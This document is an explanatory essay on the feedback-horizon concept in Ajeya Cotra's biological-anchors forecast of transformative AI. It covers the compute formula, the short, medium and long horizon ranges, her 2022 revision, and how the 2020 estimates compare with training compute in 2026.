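# How Long a Feedback Loop Do Transformative Tasks Need?

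## What a feedback horizon is

A feedback horizon is the amount of experience a learner needs before anyone can tell whether a change in how it works made the results better or worse. People, animals and firms all have one. In artificial intelligence, forecasters use the concept to estimate how much computation it would take to train a system that could transform the economy.

Feedback horizons vary widely between kinds of work. A customer-service worker finds out within minutes whether a reply solved a caller's problem, and can try a different explanation on the next call. A drug designer has to wait years, until trials in patients have ended, to find out whether a new drug works. In that time, the customer-service worker gets tens of thousands of chances to improve.

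Machine learning depends on this kind of repetition. Training a neural network means making a very large number of small corrections to its parameters, the numbers that fix its behaviour, each guided by the latest results. Larger networks need more data points, and researchers can extrapolate roughly how many from the networks they have already trained. It is much harder to say how big each data point has to be. Ajeya Cotra, then an analyst at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, described some possibilities in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, a podcast transcript (Filan 2021). A data point might be a single word that a language model tries to predict, a ten-minute game of StarCraft that ends in a win or a loss, or an hour spent on a hard maths problem before checking the answer in the back of the book. At the extreme, it might be an animal's whole life, with the only feedback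 being whether the animal reproduced. A hundred million single words is a modest amount of text, but a hundred million lifetimes would be vastly more experience.

### Effective horizon length

The usual measure of a feedback horizon is the effective horizon length, the average amount of data a model must process before one can tell, at a chosen level of confidence, whether a small change to the model helped or hurt. The term comes from Cotra (2020), *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a draft report on when developers might be able to afford to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI with an economic effect like that of the industrial revolution. Her formula for training computation includes the effective horizon length as a multiplier.

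*Beyond The Last Horizon*, a blog post by AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, reprints the definition and Cotra's list of things that can lengthen the horizon. True results may be infrequent, and the proxies for them may be noisy or biased. An action's consequences may take a long time to play out, or may depend heavily on luck. Some situations may be very rare but matter a great deal.

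In *Grokking bioanchors*, its summary of the report, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, suggests that a model answering true-or-false questions about a sentence might have a horizon no longer than that sentence. Epoch's *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* compares balancing a pole on one hand, which gives a person feedback in under a second, with running a company, where feedback takes months or years. The two horizons could therefore differ by up to eight orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

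Cotra defined effective horizon length as an amount of data, but she measures it in "subjective seconds", which sounds like a duration. A subjective second is the amount of experience a human would take in during one second, however fast the model runs. In her example, which Epoch AI repeats, people read ordinary prose at three to four words a second, so one subjective second for a language model is three or four words of text. A model that processes 3,000 to 4,000 words in one second of clock time covers about a thousand subjective seconds. A horizon of 350 words is therefore roughly 100 subjective seconds on any hardware.

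Cotra converted the data into subjective seconds so that she could multiply them by her estimate of how much computation a transformative model would perform per subjective second, which started from the human brain. This works well enough for text. For data that no human takes in at a natural pace, such as protein sequences or ten years of sales records, a figure in seconds is a judgement about how much experience the data amount to.

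A feedback horizon differs from the "time horizon" that METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reports for each new model. The time horizon is how long humans take to do tasks that the finished model can complete with a 50% success rate. It measures what the model can do after training, not how much feedback the training took.

### Outcome delay, working time and noise

Cotra's written definition and her spoken explanation don't quite match. In the interview with Filan, she described the horizon as how long a model acts in series before it gets feedback on whether it succeeded. Her written definition includes anything that raises the amount of data needed, even bad luck. The everyday phrase "long feedback loop" is less precise than either and conflates three quantities that require different resources.

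*Outcome delay* is the calendar time between a decision and the result that shows whether it was good. *Working time* is the time the learner spends acting before feedback arrives. *Noise* is the part of the result that comes from chance or causes other than the decision. Drug development involves all three. A team may work for months on a molecule, wait years for the trial, and then find that some patients would have recovered anyway.

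A made-up example shows the difference. Suppose a model is learning to plan experiments. An *episode* is one complete attempt at the task, from start to judged result. In the easy version, the model works at human speed, each episode takes an hour of work, and the result arrives at once. The model needs 10,000 episodes to become competent. It attempts 100 at a time, and the training program corrects it after each batch, so training takes 100 rounds. The variations below make the task harder in one respect at a time.

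| Version | Work per episode | Wait for result | Episodes | Total time the model must run | Calendar time for 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1 hour | none | 10,000 | about 1.1 years | about 4 days |
| Slow result | 1 hour | 1 year | 10,000 | about 1.1 years | about 100 years |
| Long work | 1 year | none | 10,000 | 10,000 years | 100 years |
| Noisy result | 1 hour | none | 1,000,000 | about 114 years | about 4 days, with 10,000 at a time |

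Cotra's report points out that the consequences of some tasks have to unfold over a long period, but the agent may only need to act for a small part of it, at the beginning. A year spent waiting for the results adds nothing to the time the model must run. Cotra expected running the environment to take far less computation than running the agent, so she counted this as a reason effective horizons might be shorter than they look.

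An environment that is itself a heavy computer simulation is an exception. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (2023) gives total training compute as proportional to (*N* + *Nₑ*) × *E*, where *N* is the number of parameters in the model, *Nₑ* is the number of parameters in a model that would take as much compute to run as one step of the environment, and *E* is the number of environment steps in training. *Nₑ* could be large for a detailed physics simulation, but it is zero for a patient or a market, where feedback takes money and years instead of compute.

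Waiting for results can make training impractical even if the model does no extra computation. Cotra told Filan that when a model needs something like 100 million data points, it is surprisingly often most effective to process 100,000 at a time in parallel and make only about 1,000 updates in sequence. If each update had to wait a year for results, training would take about a thousand years.

Long working time takes both computation and calendar time, though a faster computer can sometimes reduce the calendar time. Cotra imagined a model spending a few subjective years on a theorem or a novel, perhaps in a few hours of real time, before a human judged the result. In the table, a model running a thousand times faster would cut the hundred years in the "long work" row to about five weeks, if all the work happened inside a computer. It would not shorten the "slow result" row or reduce the number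 of operations in either row. AI Futures Project similarly calculates that a billion video games at ten hours each come to ten billion hours of play.

Long stretches of work also make it harder to assign credit. When a single verdict arrives after thousands of actions, the training program has to work out which of them deserved it. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* reports a toy experiment on exactly this. The experimenters trained networks to recognise handwritten digits, one digit per step, and made the task artificially harder by having the algorithm credit each guess with rewards from later steps too. They varied this horizon, *h*, from 1 to 256 steps. On their analysis, the random variation in each estimated correction is approximately

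Σ + Π × (*h* + 1/*h* − 2),

where Σ is the variation inherent in the task and Π reflects credit given to the wrong actions. At *h* = 1 the bracket is zero and only the inherent part remains. At large *h* the bracket grows almost in step with *h*. The number of steps needed to reach 99% accuracy should then be a fixed amount plus an amount proportional to the horizon, and the measurements followed that pattern closely, less so for short horizons and larger networks.

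So doubling the horizon does not double the training needed until the horizon is long enough to outweigh the fixed part, and the experimenters were unsure whether that happens in realistic tasks. A plain multiplier, such as Cotra's, would then overestimate the extra training needed to lengthen a short horizon. But the toy task left out a difficulty that increases the training needed for long real tasks, where a learner has to find a promising course of action before it can earn any reward. The network never had to do this because each digit was independent of the last. The same experiments included the video game Dota 2, where a model of a given size needed about 2,000 times as much training as on the digits with a horizon of one step. Training needs can therefore differ that much between tasks, though horizon length is only a plausible explanation for the difference.

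When results are noisier, the learner can compensate by collecting more samples for each correction, in proportion to the variance. The noisy row of the table assumes results with ten times the spread, so a hundred times the variance and a hundred times the episodes. Cotra gave Filan the example of an image recognition model that is told only 10% of the time, or 1% of the time, whether its label was right. The model would need many more images, but it could process them in parallel because no guess depends on the one before. Making a pot of coffee is the opposite case, because the steps (walk to the kitchen, start the pot, wait, pour) have to happen in order, but the result is clear at the end.

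Cotra had a practical reason for keeping noise apart from the length of the work. She was willing to assume that future tasks would be about as noisy as the ones researchers had already trained models on. She was not willing to assume this about length, because length was visibly growing. Systems that played Atari games in 2015 took account of rewards about seven seconds ahead; by 2020, she said, the figure for Dota and StarCraft was five to ten minutes. (Her written report puts the Dota system at about two minutes. The direction is the same.)

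### Proxies

When they can, learners usually use a *proxy* instead of waiting for the final outcome. A proxy is an early measurement that takes the place of the outcome, such as a blood marker instead of survival, or a small training run instead of a large one. In the coffee example, a trainer could reward the model for each step in the right direction as well as for the full cup. A proxy can shorten the work before feedback, the wait for it, or both.

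Human judgement is the most flexible proxy. Cotra compares it to bringing up children, who brush their teeth for a parent's approval now and get the benefit decades later. The child's feedback loop is short because the adult already knows something about the long-term effects. Similarly, a trainer can have a model imitate experts, or reward it for actions that experts expect to turn out well. Learning to predict what experts would approve of may also be easier than learning the work itself. In that case, a small number of human ratings could train a small scoring model, which could then grade a much larger model as often as necessary.

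All of this depends on the proxy tracking the outcome. More episodes average out noise but don't correct bias, so a model that practises a million times against a biased proxy will become very good at the wrong thing. Somebody has to have checked the proxy against real outcomes, which takes years in a field where outcomes take years.

Proxies are one reason a task that takes years may have a much shorter effective horizon. Another is that the horizon is an average over everything a model has to learn, and most of that may be quick to judge. Cotra's best guess for customer service was a horizon well below the length of a call, since much of the training would go into producing sensible English, where nearly every word brings feedback. She also gives the artificial example of a simulated body with many complicated joints, which earns a reward only if it moves left for 10,000 steps. The difficult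 part is learning to move at all, which can be judged quickly. Going left takes 10,000 steps to judge but requires almost no further learning. If 999 parts of the training data concern movement, with a horizon of one step, and one part concerns direction, the average horizon is (999 × 1 + 1 × 10,000) / 1,000, or about 11 steps. Cotra was unsure how closely real tasks resemble this one.

The effective horizon depends on both the task and the training method, which makes it hard to measure. Epoch describes two ways to estimate it. Researchers can train many models on the task and fit curves to the results, but this takes careful and expensive experiments, and even world-class teams have got the curves wrong. They can also reason about how long the task's feedback loops seem to be, but this probably gives too high a number, because a person learning to run a company learns a lot from feedback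 that arrives long before the annual accounts.

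## The 2020 forecast: seven orders of magnitude from one assumption

Nobody could measure the effective horizon of transformative work in 2020, because no system could do such work. Cotra had to assume one to estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 algorithms. Her median estimate was about 10³¹ floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic) if the horizon was short, and about 10³⁸ if it was long.

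The gap is a factor of ten million. In her interview with Filan, she guessed that hardware would improve by about six orders of magnitude over the following 80 years, so the choice of horizon affected her estimate more than all of that expected progress.

### The formula

Cotra's estimate is a single multiplication:

training FLOP = *F* × *H* × *K* × *P*ᵅ

*F* is the amount of computation the model performs per subjective second. Cotra's colleague Joe Carlsmith had estimated that the human brain performs roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, reasoning that each synapse fires about once a second and performs one to ten operations each time. Cotra told Filan that a transformative model might need somewhat less computation than a brain, but that human designs tend to be less efficient than natural ones (she compared cameras with eyes). On balance, she multiplied Carlsmith's estimate by ten, which makes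 *F* 10¹⁶.

*P* is the number of parameters. Neural networks at the time performed between 1 and 100 operations per parameter each time they processed an input. Cotra expected a transformative model to process between one input every ten seconds and ten inputs a second, roughly in line with human reading speeds and reaction times. These ranges allow between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ parameters. Her central value was 3 × 10¹⁴, slightly below her figure for the number of synapses in a human brain.

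A model with *P* parameters needs *K* × *P*ᵅ data points, where *K* is a constant and the exponent α sets how fast the number grows with *P*. With α at 0.8, doubling the parameters raises the number of data points by about 74%. Cotra based these values mainly on experiments with language models.

*H* is the effective horizon length, in subjective seconds per data point. Multiplying by *H* only makes sense if a model of a given size needs the same number of data points whether each lasts a second or a year. Epoch calls this the horizon length hypothesis, and found weakly positive theoretical evidence for it and inconclusive experimental evidence.

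In one of her worked examples, Cotra uses 1,700 for *K*. A model with 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters then needs 1,700 × (3 × 10¹⁴)⁰·⁸ data points, which is about 6.5 × 10¹⁴, or roughly two per parameter. If each data point lasted one subjective second, training would take 6.5 × 10³⁰ FLOP. Longer horizons multiply that figure:

| Horizon | Formula with these inputs | Cotra's median |
|---|---|---|
| 32 seconds | 2 × 10³² FLOP | about 10³¹ FLOP |
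| 8.8 hours | 2 × 10³⁵ FLOP | about 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP |
| 1 year | 2 × 10³⁸ FLOP | about 10³⁸ FLOP |

The columns differ because Cotra gave every input a probability distribution instead of multiplying single numbers. When one input is an uncertain exponent, the median of a product need not equal the product of the medians. Raising α from 0.8 to 0.9, with *K* fixed, would multiply the data by 28. The middle column covers six orders of magnitude because a year is about a million times as long as 32 seconds. The seventh order of magnitude in Cotra's medians must come from her rounding and from the distributions over the other inputs.

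In her written report, she calls the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty. In the interview, she ranked it second to the brain estimate, which enters every version of the forecast. Raising the brain estimate tenfold would also raise the total training computation by a factor of about 60, because a model that performs ten times as much computation per second would have about ten times as many parameters and so would need more data. Even so, the brain estimate would have to be off by nearly four orders of magnitude to change the total as much as the choice between a short and a long horizon does.

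### Ranges, weights and prices

Cotra considered any horizon from one subjective second to several subjective years plausible. She divided the possibilities, "somewhat arbitrarily", into three ranges, and treated each tenfold step within a range as equally likely:

- **Short:** 1 to 1,000 subjective seconds (about 17 minutes), with a median of 32 seconds.
- **Medium:** 17 minutes to 1 million seconds (about 1.7 weeks), with a median of 8.8 hours.
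- **Long:** 1.7 weeks to 1 billion seconds (about 32 years), with a median of 1 year.

The bottom of the scale is close to the length of the shortest problems researchers had already trained models on. The top is longer than a prehistoric person would have taken to grow up and have children.

The report prints 8.8 hours as the lower end of the long range. This looks like a slip, because Cotra also writes that each range covers three orders of magnitude, and 8.8 hours to 32 years covers four and a half. The median of that range would also be about two months, not the one year she gives.

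She also considered three estimates that rest on other biological quantities, or "anchors". Her weights are the probabilities she gave to each hypothesis being the cheapest that would work:

| Hypothesis | Basis of the estimate | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32, scaled up | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | The formula | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | The formula, with a horizon of 1 to 32 years but only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
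| Medium horizon | The formula | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | The formula | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | The computation in all animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than evolution | n/a | 10% |

The genome row shows how much a small model could offset a long horizon. The genome holds about 750 million bytes, and a model with that many parameters would need far fewer data points. Its median compute estimate is therefore below the medium-horizon one, even though its episodes last years. Cotra doubted that researchers could quickly design such a compact model. She found the estimate more plausible as a guess at how much of an ordinary model's training would need long episodes.

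She called the long-horizon hypothesis a "naive default" that probably overestimates the compute required. If the obvious horizon for learning new skills is several months, she thought, clever training methods might well shorten it by two or three orders of magnitude, to the medium range. Reaching the short range would take a reduction of five or six. She therefore gave the medium range the most weight, though by 2022 she had shifted towards shorter horizons.

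This reasoning doesn't determine exact weights such as 30% or 15%. She told Filan that assigning the weights was the most subjective part of the exercise and drew almost all of the criticism. As a check, she weighted all the hypotheses equally, then did the same using only the three horizon ranges. The median date hardly moved in either case, but the probability of transformative AI within five or ten years did change.

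At 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, a price Cotra used but called optimistic for 2020, the short-horizon median would cost $100 trillion and the long-horizon median a billion trillion dollars. Her colleague Holden Karnofsky, who wrote a summary for lay readers, gave a ballpark of a million trillion dollars for tasks where each attempt takes days, weeks or months.

Cotra expected spending on one training run to level off at about 1% of GDP, or roughly a trillion dollars, which buys 10²⁹ FLOP at 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. The short-horizon median requires 100 times that much compute, and the long-horizon median requires a billion times as much. The six orders of magnitude of hardware progress she expected would be more than enough for the short-horizon median, but the long-horizon median would still require a further thousandfold improvement from better algorithms.

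Cotra seems to have underestimated how fast available computation would grow. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that a critic named Crox compared her forecast with data from 2020 to 2025 and found that effective compute (computation adjusted for better algorithms) had grown faster per year than she estimated. With faster growth, models of every horizon length become feasible sooner, but a long-horizon model would still need ten million times as much computation as a short-horizon one.

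### Why training might need long episodes

Cotra thought models trained on short tasks could do a good deal of useful work. Her argument for long horizons is about what else a *transformative* model would need.

Cotra defined transformative AI as AI that raises the economic growth rate tenfold. To qualify, a model released in 2020 would have had to double the world economy by about 2024. She thought a single model could do this either by taking over so many kinds of jobs that large parts of the economy would run at machine speed, or by accelerating research so much that some other technology, such as atomically precise manufacturing, would soon raise growth instead. In either case, the model would keep encountering work that its training data had not covered, and it would have to learn that work about as efficiently as a person does.

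The usual training method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), is much less efficient. It applies the same simple correction rule to every piece of data. A professional StarCraft player trains for a few years, while DeepMind's AlphaStar trained on 400,000 subjective years of play. OpenAI's Dota system needed 7,000 years. The language model GPT-3 was trained on the equivalent of about 3,000 years of text, and Cotra still judged it much less useful than a person in nearly every job that involves language. Decades of work on SGD had not made it much more efficient, so she doubted that researchers could hand-design a learning rule as good as the human one.

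They might instead use SGD to find a model that has its own, better way of learning. This is meta-learning, and it has a longer feedback loop than ordinary training. To find out whether a change to the model makes it a better *learner*, someone has to give it something new to learn and enough time to learn it.

Cotra used evolution to estimate how much time it takes to tell which of two similar models learns better. Natural selection probably shaped the human ability to learn, along with the curiosity, attention and long childhood that support it, over hundreds of millions of generations. A generation lasted several months or years on average during the relevant period. She concluded that, naively, the comparison might take about as much subjective time as one generation.

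She suggested that such training might have many copies of a model compete and cooperate in rich simulated worlds, in episodes lasting several subjective years, under pressures like those that may have made humans intelligent. OpenAI had tried something similar on a very small scale with a game of hide-and-seek, in which teams of simulated players discovered strategies and counter-strategies that nobody had taught them.

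With one-year episodes, the formula requires about 650 trillion years of experience. The model would have to run much faster than real time, and people could take part in only a tiny fraction of its training. If it ran at a thousand times human speed and training made only a thousand corrections in sequence, the run could finish in about a year, but 650 billion episodes would have to run at once. Cotra told Filan that she was unsure whether this kind of parallel training would work at the long end of her range.

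The step from generations to training episodes is the weakest in the argument. The length of a generation determines how often natural selection produces a result, but finding out whether an animal learns well need not take that long. Selection acts only through survival and reproduction, so a quick learner that dies in a drought could leave fewer offspring than a slow one. A trainer can test learning much more directly, by giving two models the same unfamiliar task and seeing which masters it first. In her discussion of the evolution anchor, Cotra makes the related point that reproductive success was often a very noisy signal and that researchers could design cleaner tests of the behaviour they want.

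A direct test of how well a model learns still has to last as long as the learning. Cotra's examples are dogs, which take months to learn to guide the blind or herd sheep, and circus animals, which need weeks or months. If a model had to spend six subjective months mastering an unfamiliar branch of chemistry before anyone could judge how well it had learned, the horizon would be long regardless of evolutionary history. But a trainer could use early tests as a proxy, as a university does, and generation lengths don't show how well those tests would predict later mastery.

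Some evidence in 2020 also suggested that a model could learn to learn without long episodes. GPT-3 could pick up a new task from a few examples in its input, although it was trained only to predict the next piece of text. Cotra called this impressive but thought a person could do most of the tasks from the description alone in less than a minute. In her view, GPT-3's short-horizon training had taught it to learn only short-horizon tasks.

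### The price of learning a video game

Meta-learning had achieved little by 2020, which was a reason to doubt that it was the route to transformative AI. Cotra suggested that the models were too small and their training episodes too short. She tested whether this was plausible by estimating the cost of a model that could learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person.

A person needs several hours to get good at a new game. She took one hour, or 3,600 subjective seconds, as the horizon. For the size of the model, she looked at animals. Mice can learn fairly complex behaviour, and a mouse brain performs about 10¹² FLOP per second on her way of counting. She assumed a model with about a tenth of that, 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second, and 3 billion parameters. The formula gives

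3,600 × 10¹¹ × 1,700 × (3 × 10⁹)⁰·⁸ ≈ 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP,

which would cost about $200 million at 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. The printed version of the sum has 10¹¹ in the last bracket, where the number of parameters belongs. That would come to about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP and $4 billion, so Cotra evidently used the right number and copied out the wrong one.

The model would have to play for about 65 billion hours. Cotra found it unsurprising that nobody had spent $200 million on a system that could only learn video games. So the long-horizon view can explain meta-learning's poor record, but this isn't much of a test, because an experiment too expensive for anyone to run is compatible with almost any theory of why meta-learning is hard. A cheap experiment that failed would have counted against the view.

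The example does count against the genome anchor. If training needed only one hour-long data point for each of the genome's 750 million bytes, the same model would cost less than $3 million. Researchers could easily have afforded that, so Cotra took the absence of any such model as substantial evidence that the anchor was wrong.

### When skills have different horizons

*H*, treated so far as a single length, is an average over everything the model learns. In StarCraft, a player's reflexes matter all the time, tactics several times a game, and strategy over the whole game. A language model needs grammar in every sentence, but only a long story tests whether it can keep the characters consistent. Cotra had heard three views about how such a mixture averages out.

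On one view, almost all the difficulty lies in learning to predict what comes next, which provides constant feedback. The concepts a model learns this way would carry over to other work, so it would need only a little extra training on long tasks. Epoch gives language models as a possible example. Most of their training consists of predicting one small piece of text at a time, and a later phase uses human feedback, arguably with a longer horizon. Epoch suggests that forecasters might estimate the computation for each phase separately, each with its own horizon.

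Others expect long training to dominate, because even a small share of very long episodes outweighs all the others in the average. If 1% of the data points last a year, the average is at least 3.7 days. If 10% do, it is more than five weeks. If the data points are spread evenly over every power of ten from 1 second to 1 billion seconds, the average is about three and a half years, nearly all of it from the longest episodes.

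The remaining view is that skills learned on short tasks transfer to longer ones, but imperfectly, so that each longer timescale needs fewer data points than the one before. Cotra modelled this with ten levels, at 1 second, 10 seconds, 100 seconds and so on up to 1 billion. A share *q* of the data goes to the shortest level. The same share of what is left goes to the next level, and so on, until the last level takes whatever remains. The average horizon in seconds is therefore

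*q* × [1 + 10(1 − *q*) + 10²(1 − *q*)² + … + 10⁸(1 − *q*)⁸] + 10⁹(1 − *q*)⁹.

Cotra reported the results for *q* = 0.8 and *q* = 0.2, and the other rows follow from the same sum:

| *q* | Share of data points lasting 32 years | Average horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 in a billion | 9 seconds |
| 0.8 | 1 in 2 million | 15 minutes |
| 0.5 | 1 in 512 | 25 days |
| 0.2 | 13% | 4.4 years |

Each step up the scale makes the episodes ten times as long and multiplies their number by 1 − *q*. At *q* = 0.9 the two effects cancel, so every level except the last adds the same amount to the average. Below 0.9, levels with longer episodes add more than those with shorter ones. At *q* = 0.8, one data point in two million accounts for more than half of the average.

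With the inputs used earlier, an average of 15 minutes requires about 6 × 10³³ FLOP, compared with 9 × 10³⁸ for *q* = 0.2. But one in two million of 650 trillion data points is still about 330 million episodes, each lasting 32 subjective years. Someone would have to build simulations for them or find another source of such long experience. The formula counts only the computation, so a training plan with a modest average can still be impossible to carry out.

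No one had measured *q*, and it may not be the same at every level. Cotra began her research inclined to think long training would dominate and ended it very uncertain. She thought differing intuitions on this point explained much of the disagreement about timelines among the people she talked to.

Cotra had several other reasons to expect shorter horizons. Besides rewarding a model for actions that experts approve of, trainers might teach it short steps of reasoning, let it chain many of them together to reach a difficult decision, and then train it to produce the decision directly. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned board games in a broadly similar way. Some skills may also generalise to longer tasks without further training, as when a model that has learned the rules of arithmetic can add numbers longer than any it has practised on. Similarly, people plan for outcomes more than a generation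 away, although natural selection could hardly have trained them to do so directly. In other cases a model may not need long-horizon skills. OpenAI's Dota system, with its two-minute horizon, beat human players in a game that lasts 20 minutes because its excellent close combat made up for mediocre strategy. And some valuable jobs consist of short tasks, such as a venture capitalist's assessment of one company. Cotra expected these methods to take years to develop and thought they were more likely to bring horizons down to minutes by 2030 or 2040 than in 2020, but she did not build this change into her weights.

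Karnofsky reported that the forecast's technical reviewers found its treatment of task length the most contentious part. Some of them believed that the most important tasks, perhaps all of them, would turn out to be among those that take the least compute to train. He agreed that Cotra had erred on the side of caution here. He gave the example of a model that has practised writing a good next sentence a million times, which might write a whole essay by repeating that step, without ever training on complete essays. It is much less obvious that the hardest work in science breaks down in the same way, since a sequence of sensible steps can still add up to a pointless experiment.

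Epoch also leaned towards shorter horizons, because researchers had often found ways to turn long tasks into short learning problems. But it doubted that trying to work out a task's exact horizon would improve much on Cotra's broad ranges.

When Filan asked what would change her mind, Cotra described an experiment using a puzzle game in which a good player needs about an hour to solve a level and gets no score or other feedback from the game until the end. Researchers would generate enough levels to train a model, then compare the computation it needed with what the formula predicts for a horizon of 30 minutes to an hour. If the model needed much less computation than predicted, she would put a lot more weight on the short range.

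## The 2022 revision: from automating science to automating AI research

Two years after her report, Cotra had seen little sign that models could learn to learn with less compute than her formula implied. She still moved her median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040. Her biggest reason was that she had changed her mind about what the first transformative model would have to do.

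In 2020, she pictured a model that could do almost everything remote workers do, above all scientific research. Copies of it would greatly enlarge the world's supply of scientists, and technology would advance explosively. By 2022, she thought it would be enough to automate most of the tasks in one field, machine-learning research and engineering, because the resulting AI systems could soon automate the rest of science. In her simplified example, humans would need ten more years to develop an AI scientist, but AI developers that sped up progress tenfold would cut that to one year.

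The new target requires less training computation for two reasons. A model that covers one field should need fewer parameters than one that covers them all, and Cotra thought a model could learn AI development from short tasks more easily than it could learn most other kinds of research. Some of her readers doubted the further assumption of a tenfold speed-up, because experiments need computation as well as labour.

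### Practising in advance

In 2020, the case for long horizons rested mostly on meta-learning, which Cotra still expected in 2022 to take a lot of compute. But a model that only had to speed up AI research might not need to learn efficiently, because it could be trained beforehand on far more examples than any human programmer sees.

Programming offers an unusual number of examples. Cotra listed public code on sites such as GitHub, companies' private code, recordings of engineers' keystrokes, and purpose-built collections, including some that slightly smaller models could generate. She thought that code preserves most of the reasoning behind it, whereas a biology paper leaves out much of the thinking and experimentation behind its result. A model that imitates code gets feedback on every small piece of text it predicts, so its horizon is short.

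AI development also has a fairly well-defined list of things to try, such as small changes to the network's design, the loss function (the measure of error that training reduces) or the algorithm that adjusts the network to reduce that error. Where small experiments can test these changes quickly, brute-force search can replace some of the insight that other sciences need. It is less clear that small changes would add up to a tenfold speed-up.

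The argument from code is stronger for engineering than for research. A code repository shows how someone implemented an experiment, but rarely why they chose it over others or how they decided that a surprising result was a fluke. A model trained to imitate the code could learn to program very well without learning much about how to choose experiments or judge surprising results.

Cotra still expected AI systems to become fast learners eventually, through meta-learning or a learning rule much more efficient than SGD. But she now thought this would probably happen after inefficiently trained coding models had accelerated AI research. On this view, humans don't necessarily have to do the long-horizon training run with the compute estimated in 2020, because AI systems doing research may first find a method that needs less.

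She also described results that would have changed her mind about learning itself. One was a model that trained on several video games and then learned to play an unfamiliar one decently within a few hours. Another was a language model that performed well after reading only as many words as a person encounters in a lifetime. EfficientZero, a system that learned each game from a couple of hours of play, did not persuade her. It spent those hours learning basic facts, such as how the paddle moves left and right, and then searched for good moves. Cotra guessed that a person would pick up the same facts in 15 to 60 seconds.

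### A horizon of one second

In 2020, Cotra put ordinary language models, with a horizon of about one second, at the very bottom of her short range. In 2022, she gave explicit weight to the possibility that training a transformative model would take about as much computation as scaling up a language model to roughly the size of a brain. She expected developers to supplement text prediction with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, but to use many orders of magnitude less data for it.

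All else equal, shortening the horizon from 32 seconds (the middle of that range) to one second reduces her short-horizon median from 10³¹ FLOP to about 3 × 10²⁹. She also found that she had underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten. Together, the two changes cut the training cost at 2020 prices from $100 trillion to about $300 billion. That is less than the roughly $1 trillion at which she expected spending on one training run to level off.

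Several smaller considerations also pointed to earlier dates. Deep learning had kept improving with scale when it might have stalled, and models had passed some benchmarks sooner than forecasters predicted. Profitable AI products might attract more research funding than past trends suggested, and early AI systems might do some of the research.

Some evidence pointed the other way. Experiments with the language model Chinchilla had shown that training data should grow in direct proportion to the number of parameters, not as the 0.8 power that Cotra had used, so a brain-sized model would need more data than she had thought. Companies had also been slower than she expected to turn language models into useful products.

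| Probability of transformative AI | Reached by, in the 2020 forecast | Reached by, in the 2022 forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 2032 | about 2026 |
| 15% | 2036 | 2030 |
| 50% | about 2050 | about 2040 |
| 60% | about 2064 | 2050 |

She raised her probability of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35%. This roughly triples the odds, so she was treating what she had learned since 2020 as about three times as likely if transformative AI arrives by then as if it doesn't.

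Cotra called the numbers volatile, and the 10% for 2026 fits poorly with the others. The probability rises by only five percentage points in the four years to 2030, then by twenty in the next six. She also noticed that for two years people had constantly told her that her timelines were too long and almost never that they were too short, although most people outside her circle would probably have called them too short.

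### The long-horizon estimate as a bound

The purpose of the long-horizon estimate is unclear if developers never train a model on long tasks from scratch. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky agreed with critics that nobody was likely to build transformative AI by blind trial and error on such tasks. He expected narrow systems to prove useful first, attracting money and generating data about how people work with them. Developers would learn what limited these systems and redesign them repeatedly until some combination could automate enough of science, without any single giant training run for the hardest tasks.

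Karnofsky still thought the estimate could help bound the date of transformative AI. By about 2060, on Cotra's projections, developers could afford arguably the largest training runs anyone could imagine needing, with models ten times the size of a brain and tasks that take huge amounts of computation to attempt even once. They would also have had 40 years to find a cheaper method. Karnofsky put the probability of transformative AI at 50% by 2060 and two in three by 2100. He thought the probability by 2036 was at least 10% but saw little case for more than 50%, partly because it was hard to imagine enough computation by then if long-horizon tasks turned out to matter.

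This bound is looser than it sounds because it covers only the computation. Karnofsky acknowledged that giving a model enough attempts at the key tasks might be prohibitively difficult. It is likely to be hardest for tasks with the longest horizons, since nobody can set up a hundred million real companies and run each for a year.

### The 2020 medians in 2026

Cotra's medians are based on 2020 algorithms, so comparing them with training in 2026 requires an estimate of how much algorithms have improved since then. She assumed that the computation needed would halve every three years for short horizons and every two years for medium and long ones. Epoch later estimated that the computation needed falls by a factor of three every year, and Astral Codex Ten used that figure in its retrospective. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) calls its own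 estimates of algorithmic progress "still highly uncertain", so the table also shows the effect of a sixfold annual fall.

| Horizon | Median with 2020 algorithms | 2026, at Cotra's rate | 2026, at 3× a year | 2026, at 6× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 3 × 10²⁹ | 8 × 10²⁸ | 4 × 10²⁶ | 7 × 10²⁴ |
| Short | 10³¹ | 2.5 × 10³⁰ | 1.4 × 10²⁸ | 2 × 10²⁶ |
| Medium | 3 × 10³⁴ | 4 × 10³³ | 4 × 10³¹ | 6 × 10²⁹ |
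| Long | 10³⁸ | 1.3 × 10³⁷ | 1.4 × 10³⁵ | 2 × 10³³ |

GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train in 2020. According to Epoch figures reported by Astral Codex Ten, the computation available for training grew 3.6-fold a year. At that rate, the largest runs would reach about 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026, though this projection could easily be several times too high or too low for any particular model.

If compute requirements fall threefold a year, the short-horizon median is still about 20 times larger than such a run, the medium-horizon median about 60,000 times larger, and the long-horizon median 200 million times larger. At Cotra's own rates, even the short-horizon median is thousands of times larger. Developers would already have passed it only at the sixfold rate.

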